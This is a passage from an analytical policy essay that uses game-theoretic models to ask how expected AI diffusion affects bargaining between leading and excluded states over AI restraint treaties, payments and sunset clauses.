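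His framework concerns keeping capabilities from untrustworthy actors and does not include negotiation. But it also suggests why an incumbent might offer concessions in exchange for restraint, since each state that signs in good faith is one fewer to monitor. An incumbent should be willing to concede the most when its enforcement is close to its limit, while a state that will not want the capability until the price falls much further can expect little now. This leverage is separate from the state's own waiting time, because the incumbent's position worsens as the total number of potential buyers grows.

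Raising costs can also make proliferation worse. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between channels that governments can monitor and channels they cannot, and examines when a change in relative costs has this effect. If an incumbent made supervised access to its own models expensive or humiliating, it could drive a foreign government towards open models that nobody supervises.

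### What an agreement would do to the date

The diffusion date is defined for an excluded state that signs nothing, but the definition doesn't specify whether the other states sign. If the agreement collapses when the state refuses, current conditions continue and the measured lags are a fair guide. If the others sign anyway, the state faces a coalition that may control nearly all the chips and most of the research.

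Which of these happens depends on the state. An agreement to limit frontier training would make little sense to the United States without China, so China could reasonably assume that its refusal would preserve the present rate of diffusion, while Kenya could not assume the same of its own. On the last section's figures, a state that expects the capability in seven months gets about 79 out of 100. If the incumbents could sign without that state and keep the capability from it for ten years, it would get 68. Small states would therefore do better to negotiate as a bloc large enough that the incumbents could not go ahead without them.

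Chips are a coalition's strongest tool for delaying a state that refuses to join, because so few companies can make the advanced ones, and Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, so losing them would slow even China. Building a data centre is a much smaller obstacle. Finke estimates from past and planned projects that a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit could have a data centre running in four to twelve months.

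Three Berkeley professors writing in Mint in 2026 are more optimistic than most about how long control could last. Their research group proposes a "hardwired pause", in which states would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and allow only chips that run approved models, some with a model's weights built into their circuits. As older chips wore out or left service, states would lose the means of restarting a race. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. They concede that one computer training a small model might escape detection, but say that training well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

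That last comparison is slightly too favorable to the proposal, because many excluded states would be content to reach the frontier or a point some way behind it, which takes fewer chips than going beyond it. The number of chips needed also falls over time. If a forbidden capability needs 300,000 chips today and efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, it will need only 3,000 in 4.2 years. If efficiency improves by a factor of 60 each year, that takes just over one year. A decade is plausible only if efficiency gains slow sharply, which the pause may or may not cause.

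A cap on compute alone would not stop the cost of a capability from falling. Finke points out that better data and methods would keep improving models beneath the cap, and a state that refused to sign could read much of that research. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. If such restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain to 1.5 times, the cost of the billion-dollar capability in the table would take about eleven years to fall to $10 million, instead of four. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, which makes a secret programme easier to notice. But they could also move to a state that had refused to sign, which would then gain skilled people as well as time.

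An agreement would also leave followers less to copy, which is why a halt by the leader doubled the follower's wait in Gan's model from six months to twelve. 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure of thirteen months for China without distillation, but the similarity means little because that figure assumes China still has American chips.

No agreement can delay the spread of a capability that somebody has already released. AISI stresses that a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it, and that users can strip out its safeguards. The incumbents would be asking a state not to use something it can run on its own computers, and the state would be right to want a lot in return. If a treaty covers only capabilities beyond the best released model, and the main publishers of open models sign it, an excluded state could wait years for those capabilities. At present rates, open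 models reach another level of capability every few months, so some capabilities that a treaty could have delayed will be released while it is being negotiated.

### When the state wants to keep up with the leaders

Diffusion gives a state only the capabilities that the leaders had some time ago, so it is worth less to a government worried about a neighbour's air force than to one that wants AI to run a tax office. The paper on societal adaptation applies the same distinction to regulation, arguing that controls on relative performance may stay feasible for longer than controls on an absolute level, which affect more and more small developers as costs fall.

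In the last section's calculation, the capability was worth 60 to the state from the day it arrived. Suppose instead that it is worth only 20 because the state would still be seven months behind its rival. The state's share then falls from 79 to about 60, even though the capability arrives on the same day. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly because they think this would give it more leverage in negotiations. They are probably right if the other state cares mainly about its rank. A longer lead does less to weaken the bargaining position of a state that wants a fixed capability for its own use, except to the extent that the same policies also delay that capability's arrival.

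A treaty that stops the leaders changes this calculation. While they are still advancing, a follower that copies them stays behind. If they stop, the follower can catch up, and if it has not signed, nothing in the treaty prevents it from going further. Finke's worry about an outsider catching up applies here, and he thinks such a change might entitle the signatories to leave under international law. The treaty could therefore make a state that refuses to sign wait longer for the capability, but also make the capability worth more to it. For a state that could find the chips, the second effect might be larger, in which case an incumbent would have to offer it more to sign a freeze on everyone than to sign a ban that let the leaders continue.

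## Why would a state with leverage refuse restraint and not just ask a higher price?

As long as the incumbents lose more from the capability spreading than the excluded state gains from having it, some payment leaves both sides better off, however early diffusion is expected. Expected diffusion strengthens several likely causes of refusal but weakens at least two.

### What restraint is worth to each side

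Suppose the capability would be worth b a year to the excluded state and would harm the incumbents by h a year once the state had it. If the state does not sign the treaty, it gets the capability at date D. If it signs, it must wait until the treaty's sunset at date S. The treaty changes outcomes only between D and S, when the state loses b a year and the incumbents avoid h a year.

At a discount rate of r, a payment of 1 in year t is worth exp(−rt) today, where exp is the exponential function. Adding up these values from D to S gives W, the number of years of restraint after discounting:

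W = (exp(−rD) − exp(−rS)) / r

The least the state will accept is b × W, and the most the incumbents will pay is h × W. If D comes after S, W is zero.

The formula is an illustration, and the figures in the table are invented. In the table, b is 10 and h is 15 (in billions of dollars, say), the discount rate is 10%, and the sunset is at year ten.

| Diffusion date | W | Least the state accepts | Most the incumbents pay |
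|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.3 | 63 | 95 |
| 2 years | 4.5 | 45 | 68 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 24 | 36 |
| 8 years | 0.8 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 years or later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier diffusion raises both the price and the surplus the two sides can divide. That surplus is about 23 if diffusion is two years away and 4 if it is eight years away. If they split the surplus evenly, the price is 56 in the two-year case and 10 in the eight-year case, and the state gains 11 and 2 respectively. On these assumptions the refusal claim is backwards, because the state that expects the capability soonest gains the most from signing.

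A deal is possible when h exceeds b, and the diffusion date does not affect whether it does. The condition probably holds for help with designing pathogens, which most governments have little use for and which would be dangerous in careless hands anywhere. For AI that helps run an economy, b may well be larger than h. No price for restraint would then be acceptable to both sides, though the incumbents would also have little reason to want it. Capabilities that matter mainly for military rank are harder to judge, because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, so b and h may be almost equal.

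William Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models that kind of rivalry for nuclear weapons. In the model, a rising state can pay to build weapons that would improve its bargaining position against a rival. If the rival can credibly threaten a preventive war, the state does not build and gets nothing for its restraint. If the weapons cost too much, it doesn't build either. Otherwise, the rival offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state immediately accepts them.

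These deals last because the rival keeps paying. If it stopped, the state would start to build, and the two sides would no longer have the savings from restraint to share. According to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), the deal leaves the state better off than if nobody expected it to build, and the rival better off than if the state had built.

To add the saving to the illustration, suppose b and h are both 10, diffusion is two years away, and the state would have to spend 20 in year two to get the capability. That expense is worth about 16 today, so the state will accept as little as 29 for its restraint, and the incumbents will pay up to 45. If the expense falls to 2, the state wants at least 43. If the state can download the capability for nothing, there is no room for a deal.

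Falling costs can therefore hurt a state whose rivalry with the incumbent is mostly about rank. Duck of Minerva makes the same point about nuclear weapons: building them must be cheap enough to make the threat believable but expensive enough that the state would rather not carry it out. Spaniel (2016) adds in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* that rising states sometimes gain when building becomes more expensive. If everyone would rather see a dangerous capability contained, h stays above b and the deal survives even if the capability costs nothing to build.

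In his summary in Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel concludes that any explanation of proliferation has to explain why the bargaining failed.

### Disagreement about the diffusion date

The analysis so far assumes that both sides agree on D, the expected time until the capability diffuses. Suppose instead that the state expects the capability in two years and demands 45, while the incumbents expect it to take eight years and will pay at most 12, so no price satisfies both. The incumbents would meet the demand only if they believed diffusion was less than about four years away.

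Disagreements of that size are easy to imagine, since the same capability is 1.1 years away at the fastest rate of efficiency gain in the last section and 4.2 years away at the slowest. A state that believed the fast rate would ask for at least 53, and incumbents that believed the slow one would offer at most 43. Sharing evidence should bring their estimates closer together, but each side has a reason to present only the estimate that suits it.

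A deal can also fail when the state knows how far it is from the capability and the incumbents do not. Suppose the incumbents cannot tell whether a state is two years or eight years away, and can make one final offer. Either kind of state would accept 45, but a slow state's restraint is worth only 12 to the incumbents. Only a slow state would accept 8. On these figures, the low offer is better for the incumbents unless the chance of facing a fast state is above 62%. An incumbent that thinks the chances are even will therefore offer 8, knowing that a fast state would refuse it. Spaniel likewise finds that in nuclear bargaining, a rival's best offer under uncertainty can leave some chance that the state will invest in weapons.

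A state cannot get a higher price just by announcing when it will have the capability. If it wants a high price, it will say the capability is close, whether or not it is, and if it fears an attack, it will say its programme is going slowly. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) shows in a related model that a rival will ignore such statements when it cannot check them. Inspectors could make the claims believable, but by confirming that the capability is close, they would also tell the rival when to strike.

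The problem is in one respect smaller for AI than for nuclear weapons, because much diffusion happens through models that anyone can download, so their arrival is public. The incumbents could promise between 10 and 15 a year, starting when an open model passes an agreed test and ending at the sunset. Neither side would have to predict anything, since each payment would cover the state's loss that year and cost the incumbents less than the harm they avoid. The arrangement would not work for a capability that the state would have built in secret, because nobody could observe when it would have succeeded. The parties might also disagree about the test.

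### Holding out for a later deal

A state may also refuse because it expects better terms later. *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, argues that a deal to stop a state from pursuing nuclear weapons is possible only if there would otherwise be a costly conflict. On their account, such a deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when the rival believes it is close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, even though a state that breaks it faces immediate conflict and not just sanctions. A state that expects to be offered a late deal will therefore reject an early one and continue its programme. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past deals over nuclear programmes and report that the record supports them.

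A rising price does not by itself explain why a state would refuse restraint. Suppose the sunset is a fixed calendar date ten years from now and the state expects the capability in year eight. It can sell its restraint for 8 to 12 today or for 15 to 22 in year six, which is also worth 8 to 12 today after discounting. If the treaty instead lasts ten years from signing, waiting until year six raises the price to between 45 and 68. But the state would then give up eight years of use instead of two, so most of the increase pays for the longer restraint.

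Incumbents that expect to pay a lot later should be willing to pay nearly as much now. They don't, probably because early deals are harder to enforce. If an early deal is enforced only by sanctions, a state could take a generous payment, quietly continue its programme and then demand another payment for the same restraint. Incumbents that foresee this will offer little until they can enforce a deal with the threat of conflict, and by then the state has made the progress that the deal was meant to prevent.

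The theory fits a state with its own programme, such as China, better than one that waits for others to publish. Kenya does no frontier training, so it cannot strengthen its position by continuing it. It can wait for the next open release, but afterwards it may have nothing left to bargain with. Delaying a state's progress can also backfire. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a rival that, without a deal, monitors a programme and waits to attack until success seems imminent. It finds that policies meant to slow the programme or improve monitoring may encourage proliferation. Export controls on AI chips are similarly meant to slow rivals.

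Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a reason for a state to hold out even if its leverage is not growing. In his model, two states choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. They go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. They then have to enforce the deal, although each could gain in the short run by cheating.

A long future makes cheating less attractive, because the cheater loses more years of cooperation. Scholars of international cooperation had concluded that it therefore makes agreement more likely. Fearon points out that it also makes better terms more valuable, because a state will enjoy them for longer, and so gives each side more reason to hold out. In the simplest version, where the winner gets 1 a year from cooperation and the loser gets nothing, the expected delay is

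1 / (r × (c₁ + c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no deal. If both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%, the states take a year on average and agree within the first year about 63% of the time. If they discount at 5%, they take two years. These are the longest delays the model allows, and in its other outcomes the states settle sooner.

When neither state knows the other's costs, the one that suffers less without a deal holds out longer, and by delaying it shows the other side how little it suffers. A state that expects diffusion would use the same tactic. Its foreign ministry might reject several reasonable offers just to show that it can wait.

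The prediction of delay depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are available. If the sides can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, they settle at once, as in Rubinstein's game. Fearon says bargaining theory gives no clear answer on whether long delays remain when the sides have private information.

Expected diffusion should shorten this kind of delay. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, because they have less to gain by holding out. If a capability will be widely available in three years, states have little reason to spend two of them arguing over who pays to contain it. By the same reasoning, a permanent AI treaty would give the parties more to fight about than a five-year one. The diffusion date also works as a deadline that no negotiator can extend. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which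 ended in 1967, the important concessions came just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired, after the negotiators' own deadlines had achieved little.

His model offers another explanation for why no AI nonproliferation agreement has been signed. Governments that do not think they could enforce a deal have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so they will avoid the subject or sign something vague. An observer could easily mistake this for excluded states holding out for a higher price.

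### Payments that may stop

A state that gives up a capability now in return for years of payments has to believe that the payments will continue. Spaniel thinks the difficulty of making that promise credible is one of the two main reasons nuclear bargains fail, along with uncertainty. If a state expects to lose its ability to build weapons, it knows its rival will have no reason to keep paying once that happens. The state therefore has no reason to believe a promise of continued payment, even though the rival would like to make one.

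The American record has not helped. CNAS (2019) argues that from Iraq to Libya, Washington has shown that it will punish adversaries even when they limit their nuclear programmes. The Cato Institute makes a similar point about Libya, whose leader gave up his weapons programmes and was later overthrown with American and European support.

For AI, diffusion makes promises of payment more credible, because a state that can always download the capability, or build it more cheaply each year, can still retaliate if the payments stop. Suppose it receives 12.5 a year and the incumbents stop paying in year five. If it can get the capability running within days, it loses almost nothing, and the incumbents know that stopping would gain them nothing either. An excluded state should worry more about payments stopping when the capability diffuses slowly or depends on chips that only a few countries make.

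A strict treaty like Barnett's could remove this protection, because its controls on chips and research would make rebuilding slow. If a state that had signed such a treaty needed two years to rebuild, the incumbents could stop paying and still get two more years of restraint, while the state would lose use worth 20 over that time. An advance deposit of 20, perhaps held by a neutral bank, would cover the loss. Measures that make a state's restraint easier to verify can therefore make the state more reluctant to sign, unless the incumbents also give something they cannot take back.

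The state's rival also has to believe its promise of restraint. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how states use nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon without having built one, to win concessions from stronger rivals. The threat works only if the state also assures its rival that it will forgo the weapon if it gets what it wants. Otherwise, the rival would still face the weapon after making concessions. AI makes this assurance harder to give, because a state can run a model in secret far more easily than it can train one.

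### When money is not enough

The formula assumes that money can replace the capability. That may be true if the state wants economic growth. Suppose supervised access to the incumbents' systems is worth 7 a year to the state and causes the incumbents 3 of harm. With another 3 in cash, the state would be as well off as with its own system. The incumbents would lose 6 a year in total, far less than the 15 of harm they avoid. But a government that wants to control the system itself, because it fears that a supplier might switch the system off or read its data, may place no value on supervised access. If it will accept only the capability, the incumbents cannot buy its restraint, because the capability is what they want to withhold.

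Chips raise a less extreme version of the same problem. A state may ask for them to develop its own industry, and an incumbent may refuse because they would also strengthen a future rival. Fearon calls this a relative-gains problem only if the incumbent fears that the state will later use its gains against it. If the incumbent just wants to give away fewer chips, the two sides are haggling and can still agree. He thinks scholars often confuse the two. More generous terms can end a dispute over quantity, but an incumbent that fears a stronger rival needs limits on how the state uses the chips.

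Other states may get the capability whatever this state does, so its restraint may not prevent all of the incumbents' harm of 15 a year. If a fifth of the harm happens anyway, restraint saves them 12 a year. With diffusion two years away, they will then pay up to 54, and the state still accepts 45. If half happens anyway, they will pay only 34, so there is no deal. The deal fails whenever the share that happens anyway exceeds one minus b/h, which is a third on these figures. This limit doesn't depend on D.

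A state in this position would seem to be refusing restraint, but only because the incumbents had offered too little. This would be the most likely result for a small state if a single leak were enough to make a capability available to terrorists. The incumbents would gain little by paying the fifth state to abstain if they expected the sixth to publish the weights. They could make each payment conditional on enough other states signing, so that they never pay for restraint that achieves nothing. The excluded states would then have to accept that any one of them could hold up the treaty for all.

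The incumbents face a similar problem. If three of them each suffer 5 of the 15, none would pay 10 a year alone. Each would prefer to let the other two pay, so an excluded state might be offered far less than its restraint is worth to them together.

### When an incumbent attacks

Expected diffusion can also lead an incumbent to give up on bargaining and use force. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, two states divide a flow of benefits, and only one has a new weapon. Each year there is some chance that the other will get it. Once it does, it will demand a larger share, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The most it can offer in advance is to give up everything in dispute until it gets the weapon. If that is not enough, the state that has the weapon attacks.

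When both sides have the same costs of war, the condition for an attack is

p − f + kλ(p − q) > 1 + 2kλf

Here p is the chance that the armed state wins a war now, and q is its chance after the other state has the weapon. The yearly cost of war to each side is f, the yearly chance of diffusion is λ, and k is the weight the states give the future. Suppose p is 0.9, q is 0.5, f is 0.05, and a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now, so k is 9. The armed state then attacks if λ is above 5.6%. If the weapon would reduce its chance of winning only to 0.7, the threshold rises to about 17%. If the drop is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, 0.1 here, it never attacks.

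When the chance of diffusion rises over time, the armed state has more reason to attack as diffusion gets closer. It prefers to put off the costs of war, so it may wait too long if the other side gets the weapons sooner than expected. Bas and Coe argue that this preventive motive drove the early fighting in New Zealand's Musket Wars, in which Maori tribes that had recently bought firearms tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none.

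Early diffusion therefore does not always strengthen the excluded state. If the threat of attack is credible, the state may accept restraint without compensation, as in Spaniel's model. It may also hide its programme, which makes any agreement harder to verify. Spaniel's model assumes that neither side can monitor the other well enough to enforce an arms control deal, so it describes cases where states cannot trade concessions for restraint. Better verification could let states avoid some of these wars by negotiating over concessions.

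For AI, an attack might mean sabotaging a data centre, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. Bas and Coe think that such limited strikes would happen for the same reasons as full wars. But sabotage does little against a state that can download a published model, unless the attacker also disables the chips that run it. An attack is also justified only if the shift in power would be large, and a follower that receives last year's capability may not shift the balance enough if the leader keeps improving.

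### When the leader would rather race

An incumbent that expects to win outright may not want a treaty at all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices that would let AI chips prove or limit what they are used for, calculate when two rival powers would keep to a treaty and when they would join one. They set the value of the treaty to each side at 1. Winning an AI race is worth U, the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both is P, and a state's chance of winning if it races is Q. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state prefers the treaty if

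U × (1 − P) × Q < 1

They take 1.5 as a reasonable value for U and 0.1 for P, based partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, a state already in the treaty should stay unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning by cheating.

The same calculation applies to entry, except that one side may start well ahead. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. It would not join at the values in their own example, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the treaty only 1. It would join only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%. They also suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions to bring the leader in. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the lagging state, so it could give up 0.1 of the treaty's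 value and still be much better off.

In this case, the state that is behind pays the state that is ahead, whereas in the price formula the payment goes the other way. Who pays depends on what would happen without a treaty. A state that expects to get the capability anyway can ask for payment, while one that expects to lose a race may have to pay.

The figures are sensitive to the assumptions. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3, racing would be worth 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the laggard, which leaves less room for a concession but still enough. If winning were worth 2, an 80% favourite would stay out of an agreement unless the risk of catastrophe was above 37.5%. The model also has only two players, both major powers, so little can be inferred from it about states that could not win a race.

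Expected diffusion makes a treaty more attractive to the leader here, because a lead that is likely to disappear is worth less. If the laggard's progress cut the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 70%, racing would be worth 0.95 to the leader, and it would sign without any concession. A leader that expects its lead to last has more reason to race, so measures that widen the lead, such as tighter export controls, could make it less willing to sign.

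## What is a promised sunset worth if diffusion may come first?

Incumbents that do not want to pay for restraint can instead promise a date when denial or restraint will end. Expected diffusion makes a denial sunset less valuable and a restraint sunset more valuable, by an amount that depends on how fast each side expects the capability to spread.

### The end of withholding

Suppose again that the capability is worth b a year to the excluded state, which discounts the future at rate r, and that the incumbents withhold the capability until date S. Diffusion arrives at a random time, with a constant yearly rate k. If k is 0.1, the chance that it arrives within a year is a little under 10%, and the average wait is ten years. If k is 0.5, the chance is 39% and the average wait is two years.

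The promise helps the state in a given year only if S has passed and the capability has not already arrived by another route. The chance that it has not arrived by year t is exp(−kt), and a benefit of b in year t is worth b × exp(−rt) today. Multiplying the two and adding up the years after S gives the value of the denial sunset:

b × exp(−(r + k)S) / (r + k)

This is an illustration with invented figures, like the price formula in the last section. It compares the promise with permanent denial and assumes that the state may use the capability after acquiring it.

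With b = 10, r = 10%, and S = 5 years, the term Finke recommends for a cap on training compute, the promise is worth 60.7 if diffusion never comes, 18.4 if k is 0.1, and 0.8 if k is 0.5. When k is 0.5, there is only an 8% chance that the state still lacks the capability in year five. Even then, it would get the capability two years later on average without the release, so the release gives it a short head start instead of a permanent gain.

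An excluded state should discount a promised release both for the delay and for the chance that diffusion will make the release pointless. Similarly, according to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a creditor should charge an interest rate that matches the borrower's chance of default.

The table gives the value of the promise for other dates.

| Release date | No diffusion | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
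|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Year 1 | 90.5 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| Year 2 | 81.9 | 33.5 | 5.0 |
| Year 5 | 60.7 | 18.4 | 0.8 |
| Year 10 | 36.8 | 6.8 | under 0.1 |

Moving the release from year five to year two raises the promise's value by about a third if there is no diffusion, but multiplies it by six if k is 0.5. If the average wait for diffusion were only seven months, like the measured gap between American and Chinese models, a promise to release the capability next year would be worth 0.9.

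Patents can lose their value in a similar way. O'Donoghue, Scotchmer and Thisse (1998), in *Patent Breadth, Patent Life, and the Pace of Technological Progress*, define a patent's effective life as the time until it expires or a new, non-infringing product takes over the market, whichever comes first. The effective life of a denial likewise ends at S or at diffusion. If k is 0.5, a ten-year denial lasts 2.0 years on average and a five-year denial lasts 1.8, so an incumbent that cuts the term from ten years to five gives up about two months of denial on average. If k is 0.1, it gives up 2.4 years.

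A state will rarely know k. The paper on discounting, following work by Sozou, advises someone unsure of such a rate to work out the value at each possible rate and average those values, weighted by probability. If the state thinks that 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the promise is worth 9.6 to it, the average of 18.4 and 0.8. Using the average rate of 0.3 would give 3.4, which is far too low. Most of the promise's value comes from the possibility that diffusion is slow, so a government that relies on a single forecast will tend to undervalue it.

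### When the two sides disagree about diffusion

The incumbents' loss has the same form, with their yearly loss in place of b and their own estimate of k. Suppose they lose 10 for each year the state has the capability.

| Who expects fast diffusion (k = 0.5 instead of 0.1) | Cost of the promise to the incumbents | Value to the excluded state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
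| Only the incumbents | 0.8 | 18.4 |
| Only the excluded state | 18.4 | 0.8 |

The cheap-sunset claim holds when both sides expect fast diffusion, but the promise is then nearly worthless to the side receiving it. When neither side expects fast diffusion, the promise is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the incumbents, so it is no better than money. If the incumbents would lose 15 a year, as in the last section's examples, the promise would cost them 27.6, and they would do better to pay cash.

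If only the incumbents expect fast diffusion, the promise is a good inducement, since they give up 0.8 for something the state values at 18.4. But making the offer may reveal what they know. Suppose the state thinks the two rates are equally likely, while the incumbents know which is right. They offer a release in year five if the state will forgo a different, more dangerous capability, and this restraint is worth 5 to them. Incumbents who knew diffusion was slow would not give up 18.4 to get 5. The state can therefore infer that diffusion is fast and that the promise is worth only 0.8.

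An excluded state can infer less from the offer if the incumbents value its restraint highly. If they value it at 25, they would make the offer at either diffusion rate, so the state learns nothing from the offer and can still value the promise at 9.6. It should accept if it would lose less than 9.6 through restraint. An excluded state should be more suspicious when incumbents offer a large future release for a small favor than for something they badly want.

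If only the excluded state expects fast diffusion, a denial sunset is a poor inducement. Officials who run export controls probably tend to believe that the controls work, while a foreign government that has watched each new model become available for download within months may not. The two sides could still use their disagreement by agreeing on payments that start when the capability arrives, as described in the last section. If the incumbents promise 10 a year from then until year five, they expect to pay 7.7 in today's money, and the state expects to receive 23.5.

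### The end of the state's own duty

A restraint sunset has to be compared with a duty that would otherwise be permanent, and that the state would keep. From S onwards the state is free to use the capability, but it can do so only once the capability has arrived. If the diffusion date D is known, the promise is worth

(b / r) × exp(−r × M)

where M is the later of D and S. With S at year five and the other figures unchanged, the promise is worth 36.8 if D is ten years away and 60.7 if D is two years away. If the capability will never arrive, permission to use it is worth nothing.

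The two kinds of sunset are closely related when D is uncertain. The table shows what a state gains from a restraint sunset in year five, and how much more it gains if the incumbents also promise to stop withholding the capability then. The figures are rounded.

| Rate of diffusion | Restraint sunset | Added by a denial sunset | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| k = 0.1 | 42.3 | 18.4 | 60.7 |
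| k = 0.5 | 59.8 | 0.8 | 60.7 |

With both promises, the state has the capability from year five whatever happens, and this is worth 60.7. Diffusion only changes which promise the value comes from. If the state expects to get the capability without the incumbents releasing it, nearly all the value comes from being allowed to use it. A denial sunset alone would be worth nothing to a state with a permanent duty, since it could not use what the incumbents released.

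The effect of disagreement also reverses, because a state's expectation of early diffusion makes a denial sunset a poor inducement but a restraint sunset a good one. An incumbent that is sure diffusion is ten years away expects to lose nothing by shortening a state's duty from ten years to five, because it thinks the state will have nothing to use in those years. A state that expects the capability in two years would value the change at 23.9. If only the incumbent expects early diffusion, it loses 23.9 or more by shortening the duty, and the state gets nothing it values.

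When both sides expect early diffusion, a sunset on restraint can harm the incumbents more than it helps the state. If the state's use of the capability harms the incumbents by 15 a year and diffusion is two years away, release in year five loses the incumbents 91 and gains the state 60.7. On these figures, both sides would prefer permanent restraint in return for more money. But the state may not trust the incumbents to keep paying forever, and a sunset lets it stop restraining itself when the payments stop.

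The incumbents may not lose the whole 91, because in year five they can ask for another term. Under the same price formula, a further five years of restraint would then cost them between 39 and 59. The sunset mainly gives the state the right to sell its restraint a second time.

### Why a short treaty may be the stronger one

A limited term doesn't necessarily show a lack of commitment, though that is a natural worry about an agreement meant to contain something dangerous. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) reports that more agreements have a limited term than an indefinite one in a random sample of 234 international agreements. She argues that when governments can't predict how an agreement will work out, a limited term often lets them make a promise that they will keep. In an earlier formal model, Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, treats the uncertainty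 as being about how an agreement will divide the gains. States learn more with experience and can then renegotiate.

One of Koremenos's examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilize the price. Brazil and Colombia dominated the market and wanted to lock in their shares, while many African states were expanding production quickly and wanted quotas that could change. A limited term resolved the dispute because every party could accept the quotas for a few years. Agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983 changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% from the first agreement to the last. The United States joined to keep its Latin American neighbors from economic collapse during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it would probably not have accepted an indefinite commitment.

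An excluded state that expects diffusion is in much the same position as the African producers, since it expects to be stronger in five years than it is now. A permanent treaty would fix the terms when the state is weakest. A short treaty would let a state holding out for a later deal, as in Bas and Coe's theory, sign now and bargain again later. A short treaty works this way only if the state's position keeps improving while the treaty is in force. It does for a state waiting for other countries to publish, but a state whose strength comes from its own programme would have to stop that programme when it signed.

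The comparison with coffee is limited because exporters can sell more coffee for a year after quota talks fail and then agree again, whereas a state may acquire the capability if talks on renewing restraint fail, and nobody can easily check that it has given the capability up later. The incumbents therefore need to settle the next term before the current one ends. Finke adds that developers who are confident that a treaty will lapse can spend its last years preparing for a rapid expansion. An excluded state could do the same by building data centres in year four, which would make the sunset more valuable to it and worse for the incumbents.

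Finke's proposal deals with part of this. If the parties have not agreed after five years on conditions for relaxing the cap, they may extend it by two years or let it end. A two-year extension would reduce the value of the sunset from 60.7 to 49.7 for a state that expects diffusion in two years. An excluded state can block an extension as long as its consent is required. Finke mentions a variant in which a chosen group of signatories could take the agreement into its next phase without the others. A state outside that group would have no control over when its duty ended, and should value the promise less.

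### Restrictions that would have ended anyway

So far the comparison has been with a duty that would last forever. If the duty would have collapsed by S without any promise, the restraint sunset is worth nothing. If it might collapse at some rate c each year, the value becomes

b × exp(−(r + c)M) / (r + c)

which has the same form as the value of a denial sunset. When D is two years and S is five, the promise is worth 18.4 if c is 0.1 and 0.8 if c is 0.5.

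Treaties often end before their terms expire, or end despite having no fixed term. Finke's survey includes the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002 although it had unlimited duration. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had a 15-year term, but the Soviet Union collapsed before the term ended. Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, before it expired. A state that expects an AI treaty to end early should concede little for a clause that ends its duty.

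Diffusion can also cause the treaty to collapse. If the capability reaches enough states outside the treaty, its members may decide that restraint has become pointless, and the duty of restraint will end without a sunset. The claim that a promised sunset is worth little would then hold for restraint sunsets too. But the capability can reach one state without the treaty failing, and that state would then want a lawful way out.

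International law gives an excluded state few ways out of a treaty that has no end date. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a party generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on ending or withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one "not foreseen by the parties". Governments that had negotiated over expected diffusion would have trouble claiming they had not foreseen it. The more openly they discuss diffusion when they draft the treaty, the more an excluded state needs an explicit end date.

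A withdrawal clause like Finke's gives some of the same protection. But the arrival of a capability that everyone expected might not count as an extraordinary circumstance, and other members could dispute a withdrawal on that ground. Finke would also leave the clause out if no state outside the agreement could catch up.

### Promises that cost nothing

An incumbent may offer a sunset to show good faith as well as to obtain restraint. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make other states believe them. They can tie their hands, so that breaking their word would hurt them later, or sink costs, by spending money now on something such as mobilizing troops. A denial sunset that both sides expect diffusion to overtake does neither. The incumbent loses 0.8 by offering it, and an incumbent with no intention of cooperating would offer it just as readily.

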